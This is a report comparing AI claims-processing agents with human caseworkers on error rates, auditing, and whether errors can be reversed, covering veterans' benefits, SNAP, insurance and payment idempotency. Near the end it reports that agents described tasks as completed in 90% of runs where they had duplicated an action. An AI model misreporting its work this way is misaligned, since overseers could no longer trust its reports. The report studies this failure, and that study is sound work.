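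The complaints come largely from people who work with the department's software. *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reports a congresswoman's statement that some employees had seen claims technology produce incorrect information. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026), an investigation from the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism, reports that employees said an automated claims-review tool makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. A former claims rater told The War Horse that Automated Decision Support was "hit or miss". It let him process more claims, but he often had to correct it or find what it had missed.

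These accounts are good evidence that the software makes mistakes, but they don't show how often, or how many of those mistakes staff catch before a decision goes out.

Hogan's title refers to soaring errors, but the department reported in April that its accuracy was the highest in two years. The discrepancy could be partly due to what each side counts as an error. Lisa Van Haeren, who directs audits of the department's benefits for the inspector general, said in NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* that the department uses a limited checklist, while her auditors look for any departure from policy or federal law. They find a higher error rate than the department does. The department's score can rise even while errors not on its checklist become more common.

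The evidence from appeals is also inconclusive. NOTUS reports that the number of pending higher-level reviews, in which a veteran asks for a second look at a decision, has doubled since January 2025. But the department is also deciding more claims, and a senior official there said the share appealed has stayed at around 11%.

The software's effect on errors can't be separated from the effects of other changes at the same time. The department has lost 2,400 claims processors since January 2025, and it has required overtime and pressed staff to meet production targets. A lawyer who represents veterans told NOTUS that some staff have an incentive to click "approve" because the AI has indicated that a claim is good. If so, some errors result from the combination of workload and software, and a test of the software alone would miss them.

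The department can't tell from its figures whether the tool makes decisions more or less accurate. It could find out by withholding the tool from a random sample of claims and having auditors check claims handled with and without it, without knowing which were which.

The department isn't yet relying on language models to decide disability claims. Thomas says it is exploring generative AI for sorting documents and making preliminary decisions. According to The War Horse, the department has indefinitely paused a separate tool that would have proposed a disability rating for staff to approve.

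### Unemployment offices and insurers

Some state agencies and private insurers have gone further in letting AI handle cases, but their published figures mostly measure speed and volume. Kansas replaced a labour department system that dated from the 1970s with a new one that transcribes calls and decides some cases automatically. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026), drawing on reporting by Route Fifty, gives these results:

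- The old system was available only 65% of the time, and the new one runs around the clock.
- About 90% of people seeking help can now get it online.
- Training a new employee takes two weeks instead of eight.

These improvements matter to people who have lost their jobs. But none of the figures is an error rate, and the old system was so poor that almost any replacement would have looked good. PYMNTS presents Kansas as part of a move to "agentic AI", but a system can decide cases automatically by applying fixed rules, as the software for veterans' survivors does. The Kansas figures therefore provide no evidence about how accurately a language-model agent decides unemployment claims.

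According to TechSpot's *Claims adjusters say AI is making the insurance process harder, not easier* (2026), Lemonade, an insurer that has built its claims process around automation, said that its chatbot took 96% of initial claim reports by the end of 2025 and that automation handled about 55% of all claims. These self-reported figures don't distinguish correct payments from wrong ones or show how hard the automated claims were. If the automated claims were mostly the simplest ones, the 55% would be little guide to how well the software would handle the rest.

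Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers, found that 98% of the reviews mentioning AI by claims adjusters, who investigate and settle insurance claims, were negative. This was the highest share in any occupation it examined, but it doesn't measure how often the software makes errors. Adjusters who were content with their software had less reason to mention it. Glassdoor's economist also said that criticism of AI often increases when workers fear for their jobs, and employment of claims adjusters fell by 21% in the year to May 2026.

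A former employee of a large insurer said that its AI often misclassified new claims and wrote faulty summaries, so adjusters had to redirect the files and deal with the errors. The insurer had intended to speed up simple claims and send difficult ones to people, but adjusters lose time on both when the software sorts claims badly. TechSpot adds that customers often don't know when AI has caused a mistake and may blame the adjuster. An insurer that relied on complaints to monitor its AI would therefore miss some errors and attribute others to its staff.

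### Audits compared with benchmarks

Audits can find problems that benchmark designers deliberately remove. Researchers usually treat a task with contradictory instructions as faulty and drop it, as Rabanser and colleagues did with some of τ-bench's airline tasks. The burial office couldn't drop the 7% of claims in which its manual contradicted itself. Benchmarks also keep the rules fixed, while the most common wrongful refusal in the burial audit came from a change in the law. Only an audit can show what an organisation does after an error, such as closing a correct report of a defect without fixing it.

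Benchmarks are better than audits for comparing systems, because researchers can give the same case to several agents, or to the same agent many times, and they know the intended answer. Auditors see each claim once and have to work out the answer from the file, which may be incomplete. None of the three audits included a comparable group of claims processed without the software.

Audits are also slow. The survivor benefits audit came out 20 months after the last decision it sampled, and the burial audit more than 15 months after. An office that updates its agent every few months would get the audit results long after it had replaced the version audited.

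Audits and published reports don't cover a random selection of cases either. Inspectors tend to look where they expect trouble. Weighting corrected for this in the survivor benefits sample, but the burial audit covers only claims with a funeral bill. The survivor audit also examined only granted claims, so it can't show how many eligible people waited longer because the software passed their claims to staff unnecessarily. Companies can choose which figures to publish and have an incentive to pick flattering ones. Employees are more likely to contact a reporter about a tool that fails than about one that works.

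An office with audited files could combine some of the strengths of both methods by testing an agent on closed cases whose correct outcome auditors have established. It could repeat the test after every update, and the cases would include the poor scans and conflicting forms that simulations tend to leave out. The office would first have to remove everything added to each file after the original decision, so that the agent couldn't read the correct outcome there.

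## How often human caseworkers err

An agent that gets one case in ten wrong could be better or worse than the people it would replace. Official audits and statistics show that offices staffed by people make many mistakes. But few of the published error rates can be compared directly with an agent's test score, because some count cases and others count money, and some include claimants' mistakes as well as the office's.

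### Reductions in veterans' pay

Before the US Department of Veterans Affairs cuts or ends someone's disability pay, it must send a letter explaining why and allow 60 days for the veteran to reply with evidence. VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026) estimates that staff made at least one error in about 9,300 of the 27,100 such cases closed in 2024, or 34%. Inspectors based this on a random sample of 229 cases, and the department agreed with their findings. The errors were of four kinds, and some cases had more than one:

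- In about 4,000 cases, the veteran didn't get proper notice. Some letters gave the wrong reason for the cut or left out the right to a hearing.
- In about 2,900, staff didn't correctly update the sheet that summarises the veteran's ratings.
- In another 2,900 or so, the change took effect on the wrong date.
- In about 1,000, staff proposed a reduction but the file showed no date for a final decision.

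About 4,000 cases, or 15% of the total, led to a wrong payment. In some of these, a procedural error became an outcome error. In one case, staff reduced a veteran's rating for a heart condition from 100% to 10% because they believed the original rating had been a mistake, but the letter to the veteran said the condition had improved. The inspectors counted the reduction as an underpayment of about $26,600, whether or not the lower rating was right, because the department can't cut someone's payments without proper notice. In another case, staff proposed reducing a rating for lung cancer, then cancelled the item that tracked the proposal. Nobody made a final decision, and the department overpaid the veteran by about $43,000 over 16 months.

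### A harder class of claims

Error rates were much higher for claims from veterans who say their disabilities prevent them from working. The department can pay these veterans at the 100% rate even if their combined disability rating is lower. Staff have to judge whether the disabilities connected to military service rule out steady work, setting aside the effects of other conditions. VA OIG's *VBA Needs to Improve the Accuracy of Decisions for Total Disability* (2024) estimates that 74% of grants and 76% of denials over a 12-month period had at least one error.

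| Kind of error | Grants | Denials |
|---|---|---|
| Led to a wrong payment | 26% | 10% |
| Could have affected benefits but didn't lead to a wrong payment | 29% | 30% |
| Broke procedure without directly affecting benefits | 50% | 58% |

Wrong payments were more common among grants, partly because a grant needs a start date and an error in that date makes the amount wrong. The inspectors estimated at least $84.7 million in underpayments to veterans and $9.8 million in overpayments.

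Employees at every level of experience made these errors, so inexperience doesn't explain them. The department's software contributed, because it didn't prompt staff to consider an earlier start date, and a function that should have filled in the disabling conditions wasn't working properly. The human error rate is therefore the rate for people working with imperfect software.

### How the department can also report 94% accuracy

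The department's 94% accuracy rate, which these figures seem to contradict, is for individual issues. Its rate for whole claims is 83%. Government Executive quotes a department official as saying that the department reports by issue because a whole-claim rate counts a claim as wrong if one issue is wrong, which hides where the problems are. The issue rate is therefore useful for training staff, but the 83% rate is the right one to compare with an agent's whole-case score, because benchmarks usually fail a whole case for one mistake.

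The audits also covered unusual cases. If 2% of an office's claims are of a difficult kind, and errors occur in 75% of those and 15% of the rest, the overall error rate is only 16.2%. A national average can seem acceptable even when most people with one kind of claim receive a faulty decision.

The rest of the gap probably comes from the department's narrower checklist, since the inspectors also count procedural errors that don't affect benefits. If only wrong payments are counted, the audits' error rates fall to 15% for reductions, 26% for grants to veterans who can't work and 10% for denials. These rates are not far from the 17% of all claims in which the department finds an error, although the two measures aren't equivalent and the audits cover earlier years.

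### Food benefits

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households in the United States buy food. States run it, and each month they recheck a random sample of their cases. Federal reviewers then recheck some of those. The US Department of Agriculture, which oversees the programme, reports that states paid 10.62% of benefits wrongly in the 2025 fiscal year, a total of $10.1 billion (USDA, 2026).

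This rate is a share of money, and it adds underpayments to overpayments. The share of households with errors can be much higher. USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Quality Control Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2025) puts the error rate for that year at 11.68% of money and 16.07% of households receiving benefits. In Texas, 13.75% of households received a wrong amount, but the errors came to only 6.70% of the money. All these rates exclude small errors, defined in 2023 as those below $54.

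Claimants caused many of the errors, for instance by not reporting income. The 2023 report attributes 42% of the error to claimants and 57% to state agencies, whose mistakes therefore came to 6.65% of benefits. Agencies were responsible for about half of the overpayments but 82% of the underpayments. Their error rate is a better baseline than the total for an AI agent that would take over their work, because an agent that received the same incomplete information from claimants would repeat many of the claimants' errors unless it asked better questions.

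The payment error rate also includes some procedural errors. Rosenbaum and Bergh explain in *SNAP Includes Extensive Payment Accuracy System* that since 2022 reviewers have counted the whole benefit as an overpayment when a case has certain procedural errors. In Georgia, one missed checkbox can make a household's periodic report incomplete. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia had third highest SNAP payment error rate in country in 2024* (2025) reports that the entire benefit then counts as an error, even if the household received the right amount.

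A separate rate covers households that a state refused or cut off. USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) puts it at 43.81% for the 2024 fiscal year, which was still the latest national figure in June 2026, according to the anti-hunger group FRAC (2026). It doesn't mean that 44% of these households should have received benefits. A decision counts as faulty if it was wrong, if the notice was late or unclear, or if staff didn't follow procedure. USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* breaks down the similar 2023 rate:

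- The decision itself was inaccurate in 17% of cases, and in another 2% the basis for it was insufficient.
- The notice contained inaccurate information in 18% and was unclear in 15%.
- Staff acted late in 13% and too early in 3%.
- The household received no notice in 7% and a late one in 4%.

An error rate of about one in six cases is still high when a wrong decision can leave a household without money for food.

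FRAC argues that states are pushing eligible people out because the government penalises payment errors and doesn't reward access. It cites sharp falls in the number of people receiving benefits, such as a 50% drop in Arizona between January 2025 and February 2026. Falling numbers can have other causes, and the latest error rate for refusals is too old to test the claim. But an office can lower its payment error rate by refusing doubtful claims, so any comparison of AI agents with staff should cover refusals as well as payments.

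### Unemployment benefits and injured federal workers

States paid 13.14% of unemployment benefits wrongly in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Department of Labor's *Improper Payments Historical Information*. The rate has been above 9% every year since 2004 and peaked at 21.52% in 2022. Overpayments make up nearly all of the error. The department's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Payment Integrity* puts them at 12.65% and underpayments at 0.50%.

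The Department of Labor's *UI Payment Integrity* explains that these figures come from investigations of about 24,000 sampled cases a year. Investigators look for mistakes by claimants and employers as well as by the agency, and some payments that were correct on the information available at the time turn out to be wrong later. For example, an employer may reply late to a question about why someone left a job. No caseworker could have avoided such an error from the file alone, so 13% overstates how often staff misjudge a claim.

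The rate also misses people who wrongly received nothing, because the sample contains only payments. States check denials through a separate programme, Denied Claims Accuracy. *Workers Denied* (2025), by the workers' rights campaign group NELP, recommends using that programme to find out where improper denials come from.

The same department's compensation scheme for injured federal employees had a much lower error rate, 2.78% of payments in 2025. This doesn't show that its staff are more careful, because the scheme has different rules and relies on an automated system to pay medical bills. Reported error rates can also depend on how they are estimated. The scheme reported a rate of 0.02% in 2008 and 2.50% in 2014, and the department changed its estimation method between those years. The 125-fold increase probably reflects the new method far more than any change in the work.

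| Programme | Error rate | Share of what | Kind of error | Whose mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reductions in veterans' disability pay, 2024 | 34% | Cases | Outcome and procedural | The office |
| Claims from veterans unable to work | 74% of grants, 76% of denials | Cases | Outcome and procedural | The office |
| SNAP payments, 2025 | 10.62% | Money | Outcome, with some procedural | The office and claimants |
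| SNAP refusals and terminations, 2024 | 43.81% | Cases | Outcome and procedural | The office |
| Unemployment payments, 2025 | 13.14% | Money | Mainly outcome | The office, claimants and employers |
| Payments to injured federal workers, 2025 | 2.78% | Money | Mainly outcome | The office, medical providers and claimants |

### When reviewers disagree

All these rates depend on a reviewer deciding what the right answer was, and reviewers don't always agree. In SNAP, state and federal reviewers examine some of the same refusals and terminations. Overall, the states reported faults in 43.06% of cases in 2023, close to the validated federal rate of 44.52%, and the two rates were identical in ten states. But Idaho reported 6.77% compared with a federal rate of 16.50%, and Guam reported 51.43% compared with 77.97%. Reviewers probably disagree more often than these gaps suggest, because a case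 that only the state faulted can cancel out one that only the federal reviewers faulted.

Reviewers inside the Department of Veterans Affairs disagreed about whether staff adequately explained their decisions to grant benefits to veterans who can't work, so the same explanation could pass one official review and fail another. A team that visited 20 offices checked 200 of these claims and found 88 errors, 43 of them inadequate explanations. Inspectors from the department's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) found similar faults and estimated that 39% of grants lacked required information. The department's quality assurance office at first disagreed with both, saying that the standard text inserted by the department's software was enough, but later said the manual needed revising.

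These are disagreements between reviewers, and two caseworkers who decide the same claim from scratch might disagree more often. When two people give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, if the question has a right answer. So if two caseworkers disagree on 20% of files, their average error rate is at least 10%, or about 11% if they are equally accurate and their errors are independent.

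Disagreement also limits what a test can show about an agent. If a tester uses one of these caseworkers' past decisions as the answer key, a perfect agent would score only about 89%, because the caseworker's mistakes would count against it. An agent that learned to copy the caseworker's habits could score higher while making worse decisions.

Sometimes the rules support more than one answer, as the department's manual did for some burial claims. Two caseworkers can then decide the same claim differently without either making an error in the usual sense, though the claimant's result still depends on who handles it. A tester could accept any answer the rules allow and report separately how often the agent and the staff each treat similar claimants differently. If the tester accepted only one answer, the others would be scored as errors even though the rules allow them.

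### What a fair comparison needs

The published error rates for software and staff aren't directly comparable. The department's survivor benefits software made a wrong payment in about 5% of its grants, while staff made a wrong payment in about 15% of benefit reductions. Reducing a benefit is a different task from granting one, and staff handle the claims that the software can't grant. To compare an agent with people, an office has to give both the same mix of cases, including incomplete ones and those that the agent would normally refer.

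A fair comparison of caseworkers and an AI agent requires giving both the same information. A caseworker who can phone a claimant or ask a colleague has an advantage over an agent that has only the file. Testing both on closed files removes that advantage, but it also leaves out a skill the office relies on, which is finding information missing from the file. Randomly assigning new cases to staff or the agent would keep that skill in the test, but it would expose real claimants to the agent's errors unless someone checked its work before anything was sent out.

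Graders should use the same checklist for people and agents, and should not know who did the work. If they assess people with the department's limited checklist and an agent with VA OIG's, they will find more errors in the agent's work even if both did identical work. Senior staff in the department's claims offices spend about 21 minutes on average reviewing a claim before they authorize it, so a person who has to finish in five minutes, or who has a whole morning, would give a misleading baseline.

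The most common mismatch in comparisons of AI agents with human caseworkers is probably between one agent and a whole office. A veteran's disability claim usually passes through several people. One gathers the evidence, another decides the claim, a third reviews the decision and prepares the payment and letter, and a senior colleague authorizes it. Audits count the errors that remain after these steps, whereas most benchmark scores count the agent's errors before anyone has checked its work. If colleagues catch half of the first worker's mistakes, a final error rate of 15% means the first worker got 30% of cases wrong. An office can fairly compare an unchecked agent with the 30%, or an agent plus its reviewers with the 15%.

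The timing of the supervisor's check also matters. When staff want to reduce a rating they think was a mistake, a manager has to approve the proposal, but often nobody has to approve the final decision. Most of the errors in summary sheets and start dates arose at that later stage. If an office replaced only its first-line staff with an agent, its final decisions would still often need no approval.

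The test also has to be large. To reliably distinguish an error rate of 15% from one of 10%, an office would need about 680 cases handled by staff and another 680 handled by the agent. It could use fewer if both handled the same cases.

Neither the veterans' audits nor the two healthcare benchmarks meet these conditions. The small human trial by Chen and colleagues comes closest. A healthcare worker passed 13 of 15 cases, while the best agent passed 28% of attempts across the full set. That gap is too large to be luck, but the trial tested only one worker, who had no supervisor to catch the two mistakes. It therefore can't show how today's agents, with reviewers, compare with the staff of a real insurer or clinic.

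### How human errors differ in kind

Human error rates vary widely from place to place. In 2024, the share of SNAP refusals and terminations with faults ranged from 7.07% in South Dakota to 82.30% in Georgia. An agent that matched the national average would make far fewer errors than Georgia's caseworkers but far more than South Dakota's, so an office should judge an agent against its own staff's error rate.

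An individual's workload also usually limits how many cases their mistakes can affect. Senior staff who authorize veterans' claims handle roughly 1,500 a year on average. If one of them misunderstands a rule, they can mishandle only the claims in their workload that the rule applies to, and a colleague who understands it may catch some of the errors. A single AI agent could process all 27,100 benefit reductions with the same misunderstanding.

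Suppose an office has 20 caseworkers with equal workloads, and each has an independent 5% chance of misreading a new rule. On average, 5% of the cases under that rule go wrong. There is a 64% chance that at least one person misreads it, but only about a one in 3,000 chance that more than five do. If one agent with the same 5% chance replaces them all, the average is unchanged, but there is a 95% chance that no case goes wrong and a 5% chance that every case does.

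Real caseworkers aren't that independent, however, because they share manuals, software and managers. In Alaska, more than half of the households on SNAP received a wrong amount in 2023, and nearly 60% of the money was overpaid. *Do states accurately determine eligibility and benefits?*, an analysis on a personal website, attributes this to the misapplication of a waiver. That explanation fits USDA's figures, which attribute 97% of Alaska's error to the agency and 3% to claimants. New Jersey's payment error rate rose from 6.24% to 35.70% in one year. The cause was probably a shared one, such as a faulty instruction or a change in what reviewers counted, because caseworkers across a state don't all become careless at once.

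A single caseworker can also make errors on the scale of an automated system. VA OIG's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) describes a senior employee in Philadelphia who authorized about 85,300 veterans' claims in three years, 19 times the national average for the job, and spent an average of 4.7 minutes on each. Inspectors sampled 32 of the 15,600 decisions from the first half of 2024 and found errors in 27, which suggests that about 13,200 were faulty. Because the sample was so small, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 67% to 95%. Colleagues introduced some of the errors, but this employee was responsible for the final check.

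The office's quality reviews covered under 1% of the employee's work, and the employee met the quality standard in all three years. A department official agreed that three reviews a month might be too few. But three a month would still have been about 18 reviews in the six months the inspectors examined, and about 15 of those should have failed by the inspectors' standard. The reviewers were probably applying a narrower standard or missing errors, so reviewing more claims in the same way would probably not have helped much.

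District directors noticed in 2023 that the employee was working too fast to do the job properly, and one called the pace a "red flag". Local managers defended the employee, who accounted for more than 35% of the office's annual target for completed claims. They then set a limit of eight to ten authorizations an hour, but this didn't ensure that anyone read the documents. Offices expect an AI agent to be fast, so its speed wouldn't alert them to the same problem, and they would have to check which documents it opened.

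Shared human errors can be slow to correct even after someone finds them. In March 2024, the department told its offices that staff were closing an alarming number of proposed benefit reductions without a final decision. Quality staff didn't follow up. When inspectors looked at 20 files from 2025 that had no date for a final decision, they found that nine had never received a decision. An office can change an agent's instructions for every case at once, but it has to retrain people one by one. That makes a shared error easier to correct in an agent, provided somebody notices it and the new instruction works.

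## Which errors can be reversed

The harm an error does depends partly on whether someone can undo it. A wrong payment that an office recovers the next day matters much less than a wrongful denial that stands for years, although auditors may count each as one error. Undoing an error can mean restoring the software to its earlier state, correcting the official record, or repairing the harm to the person affected, and an office can do the first two without doing the third.

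### Software, records and people

Suppose the agent submits the scan request without the statement about treatment, and the insurer denies it. The clinic can restore its own software almost at once by removing the false entry from the case file, but the denial would remain in the insurer's system. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) point out in *Revisable by Design* that developers can always roll back an agent's context by deleting the later text, but can only partly roll back what the agent has changed in the world. The restored agent might also misread the consultation note again. Most of the failed agents that Wang and colleagues studied would probably have repeated their mistakes too.

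The clinic needs the insurer's help to correct the official record. The specialist writes the missing statement, the clinic sends it with an appeal, and the insurer replaces the denial with an approval.

If this takes six weeks, the man has gone six weeks without a scan that was meant to show how far his cancer had spread. The scan is now approved and the software and the record are correct, but he may have permanently lost the chance of a treatment that would have helped.

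Financial losses are easier to repair, though a late payment may not undo everything the loss caused. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, use the term "phantom compensation" for reversing an action after an outsider has already reacted to it. Their example is a supplier that acts on an offer before the buyer withdraws it. Similarly, a benefits office could restore a family's payments after their landlord has evicted them.

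*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. The scan request fails the last two, because the clinic can't edit the insurer's records and the insurer has already acted on the packet.

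Restoring an old copy can also do damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved file after a second person had edited it, they erased that person's work. Merging the versions preserved both sets of changes if they were in separate paragraphs, but someone still had to resolve overlapping changes. A clinic that restored yesterday's copy of a patient's chart could delete a note that a nurse wrote this morning, so correcting only the wrong entry would be safer.

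### Holding actions before they take effect

The most reliable way to reverse an action is to hold it until someone or something has checked it. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a harness that does this for a whole task:

1. The agent changes copies of internal records, and the harness puts every outgoing message or submission in an outbox.
2. When the agent finishes, the harness checks the task as a whole, including where the information in each outgoing item came from and whether the agent had authority to send it.
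3. If the task passes, the harness saves the changes and releases the outbox. If it fails, the harness discards both.

In 45 workflows designed to contain a violation, an ordinary harness let every violation take effect. Methods based on existing safeguards stopped 14 in advance, and Cordon stopped all 45. But these were breaches of policy, such as a secret from a log ending up in a message to colleagues, so the result is weak evidence that a check would notice a missing statement about treatment in a consultation note.

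Holding also has limits. A clinic can't find out whether an insurer will approve a request without sending it. If a case needs irreversible actions at two organisations, such as a payment by a bank and a notice to another agency, no harness can guarantee that either both will happen or neither will. Trofimov and Novikov explain that such a guarantee would require both organisations' systems to support a preparatory stage before the final commitment.

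### Payments that go out twice

An agent can also make a correct payment without getting confirmation that it went through. Suppose it pays a survivor $1,200 and the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. The agent gets only a timeout, which it would also get if the payment had failed. If it sends the request again, the survivor gets $2,400. But if the payment had failed and the agent didn't resend the request, the survivor would get nothing.

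The usual way to prevent duplicate payments is a request identifier, which programmers call an idempotency key. The harness creates one identifier for the intended payment and sends it with the request. The payment system stores the identifier with the result. If a second request arrives with the same identifier, the system returns the stored result instead of paying again, so the agent can safely resend the request until it gets an answer.

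*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope with lost confirmations. It ran two small open models through 12 simulated workflows, including a wire transfer and a subscription renewal. Each of the 2,880 trials paired a normal run with one in which an action took effect but the confirmation never arrived. Agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. In the trials where they did, they recovered from the lost confirmation only 46.7% of the time. When the harness simply sent failed requests again, 53.3% of trials produced a duplicate.

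Attaching identifiers raised recovery from 42.8% to only 53.5%, because just three of the 12 operations recognised them. Recovery was 100% on those three. The researchers later ran the test with two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, and made all 12 operations recognise identifiers. Recovery reached 97.2%, with no duplicates.

Without identifiers, these newer models recovered in only about 21% of trials under the simple retry method. That method resent any failed request up to three times, so the result probably reflects the retry rule more than the models' judgement. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models that could decide for themselves whether to retry, in 25,930 runs across six simulated services, including billing, email and support tickets. Six leading models, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, almost always checked whether an action had taken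 effect before repeating it. Adding automatic retries that the model couldn't see cut the share of runs in which every action was done exactly once from 72% to 50%.

Checking doesn't help when the first request is still on its way. The agent looks for the payment, finds nothing and sends another, and then the first one arrives. It also doesn't help if the network delivers one request twice, because the agent sees no error and has no reason to check. Li's results show how much depends on the service accepting identifiers:

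| What went wrong | Duplicates, six leading models | Duplicates, four models, few services accept identifiers | Duplicates, same four models, every service accepts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The confirmation was lost | 0.5% | 9% | 4% |
| The request took effect after the timeout | 56% | 61% | 9% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 74% | 7% |

Waiting before checking works if the office knows the longest possible delay. But when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a policy of waiting an hour succeeded in 84% of runs and took about 50 minutes per run. Having the harness attach identifiers automatically succeeded in 94% of runs and took a minute and a half.

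A way of checking can even make things worse if it is out of date. Agents duplicated about 30% of the actions they could look up, but only 13% of those they couldn't. When they couldn't look an action up, they usually asked a human operator, who knew the answer. An office whose payment list updates overnight might therefore do better to have its agent ask a person than consult the list.

These tests used simulated services, and the researchers introduced the faults deliberately, so the percentages don't show how often real payments go out twice. Li's instructions also told agents to do everything exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicates became more common, especially among weaker models.

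### When the agent rewrites its request

An identifier prevents duplicates only if the retry carries the same one as the original request. Ordinary software resends a stored request unchanged, but a language model may write the request afresh. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) computes the identifier from the agent's name, the type of action, the contents and the approximate time. If an agent first describes a payment as "burial transport" and then as "transport for burial", the identifier changes, so the payment system treats the retry as a new payment and pays twice.

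An agent that chooses its own identifiers can also make the mistake of changing the identifier when it retries a request. In Li's tests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original identifier created a duplicate. In two other retries, the agent changed the identifier, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end, and both created duplicates. More often, the agent sent the first request without an identifier, and 68% of the 56 retries that followed such requests created duplicates.

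A harness can prevent this by basing the identifier on the claim number and payment period, storing it before the first attempt, and resending the saved request without asking the model to rewrite it. An identifier based on the contents alone can also cause a missed payment. If a claimant is owed identical payments for two different months, the system may mistake the second for a repeat and withhold it.

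Identifiers for single requests also help little when a job stops halfway. In four of Sah and colleagues' workflows, the fault occurred after only some of the changes had taken effect. Resending never led to a full recovery, with or without identifiers. Checking first worked in 26% of trials, and all the successes came from one workflow where the agent could see the partial result and had a permitted way to finish the job.

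### Making up for an action nobody can delete

Once a payment or letter has gone out, the office can only offset it with a second action, which software engineers call a compensating action. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, describe an established design called a saga, which breaks a long job into small steps and pairs each with an action that undoes it, such as a cancellation for a booking or a refund for a charge.

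*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) cautions that, in sagas in general, a compensating action needs its own permissions, can itself fail, and may not reverse every consequence. For example, a letter correcting a wrongful denial can get lost in the post or reach someone who has already given up on treatment. The agent can also compensate for something that never happened. If a charge times out and the agent refunds it without checking whether it went through, the customer may receive money they never paid.

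Agents often can't tell from a tool's description whether they could undo its effects. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools available through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to software. Publishers can label a tool as destructive or safe to repeat, but the standard labels don't include instructions for undoing an action. Excluding one publisher that supplied 45% of the tools, 47% had no labels. An office therefore has to work out how to reverse each action before it gives an agent access.

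### Appeals, reopened claims and repayments

Administrative systems have their own ways of correcting errors. A US taxpayer whose agent missed a deduction can claim a refund by filing an amended return, usually within three years of filing the original. If the agent left out income, an amended return corrects the record, but the taxpayer normally owes interest on the late tax and may owe a penalty.

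In health insurance, the main remedy for a wrongful denial is an appeal. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers the private plans that many older Americans choose in place of traditional Medicare. Insurers denied 4.1 million requests (7.7%) in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. Insurers therefore reversed about 380,000 denials (9%) in full or in part, and roughly 3.6 million were never appealed.

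As KFF notes, an appeal may succeed because the clinic supplied a document missing from the original request, as in the scan example, so a successful appeal doesn't prove that the insurer misjudged that request. People probably appeal their strongest cases, so the 80.7% rate can't be applied to the denials nobody challenged. But if just one in ten or so of the unchallenged denials was wrong, there would be as many uncorrected errors as successful appeals.

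Appeals take much longer for Social Security disability benefits, which support people who are unable to work. The decision counts in the table are for the 2025 fiscal year and come from Ortiz Law Firm. The average time for the first decision comes from AARP, and the average times for appeals come from the Social Security Administration (SSA).

| Stage | Decisions | Approved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
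| First decision | 2,246,542 | 36% | About 6½ months |
| Reconsideration by a different examiner | 584,625 | 16% | 241 days |
| Hearing before a judge | 277,740 | 50% | 284 days |

If one year's figures are a fair guide to what happens to a group of applicants, about 41% of those refused ask for a reconsideration, and about 16% of those refused eventually win, either at that stage or at a hearing. Someone who wins at a hearing has waited about 17 months since the first refusal, plus the time taken to file each appeal. Some applicants win because their health has worsened or they have found new evidence, so a win doesn't necessarily mean the first decision was wrong. A bill introduced in April 2026 would let applicants skip reconsideration and go straight to a hearing. The bill's supporters argue that reconsideration adds eight months on average, according to the Empire Justice Center.

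A back payment can then make up the missing benefits, but it doesn't undo the debts or missed treatment of those 17 months. Its size depends on the effective date, the date from which the office owes the benefit. Someone who gives up on an appeal and applies again may get a later effective date and lose the benefits for the months in between.

Recovering an overpayment can leave someone in debt for a mistake they didn't make and may not have noticed, but if the office doesn't recover it, the public bears the loss. In Public Radio East's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims*, the disability lawyer Claire Hillan Sosa says that the Department of Veterans Affairs usually doesn't create a debt when the error was its own. (The headline overstates the audit, which found that the evidence supported most of the grants.) The department can still propose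 to end a benefit that it granted by mistake, and the family then has a limited time to request a hearing.

### People who never learn of the error

A right of appeal makes an error reversible only if the person knows about the decision, suspects that it is wrong and acts before the deadline. Suppose an office wrongly denies 1,000 claims. If 90% of the claimants get a notice they can understand, 40% of those appeal and 80% of the appeals succeed, the office corrects 288 errors and 712 stand. Even if every appeal succeeded, 640 errors would stand because those claimants didn't appeal.

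Missing or incomplete notices make this worse. Some households that were refused food benefits or cut off from them in 2023 received no notice, and the burial software's letters often left out transport costs. The people affected had little reason to think there was anything to appeal.

The law sometimes allows more time when a notice is defective. Hillan Sosa says that if a letter denying survivor benefits lacked a legally required item, the decision isn't final and the claim technically remains pending. The survivor can ask for a new decision and keep the original effective date. But this helps only those who discover the defect, and survivors are unlikely to notice it from the letter itself.

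An office can reopen cases itself instead of relying on claimants, as the Department of Veterans Affairs did with its burial claims. To do this, it has to know which cases an error affected. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep information between sessions, recommends linking every outside action to the records that justified it. If a clinic then discovered that its agent had been using last year's insurance policy, it could list every request based on that policy. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered any way to roll back changes.

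The agent's report is unlikely to prompt a review. Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated an action.

### How many agent actions are irreversible

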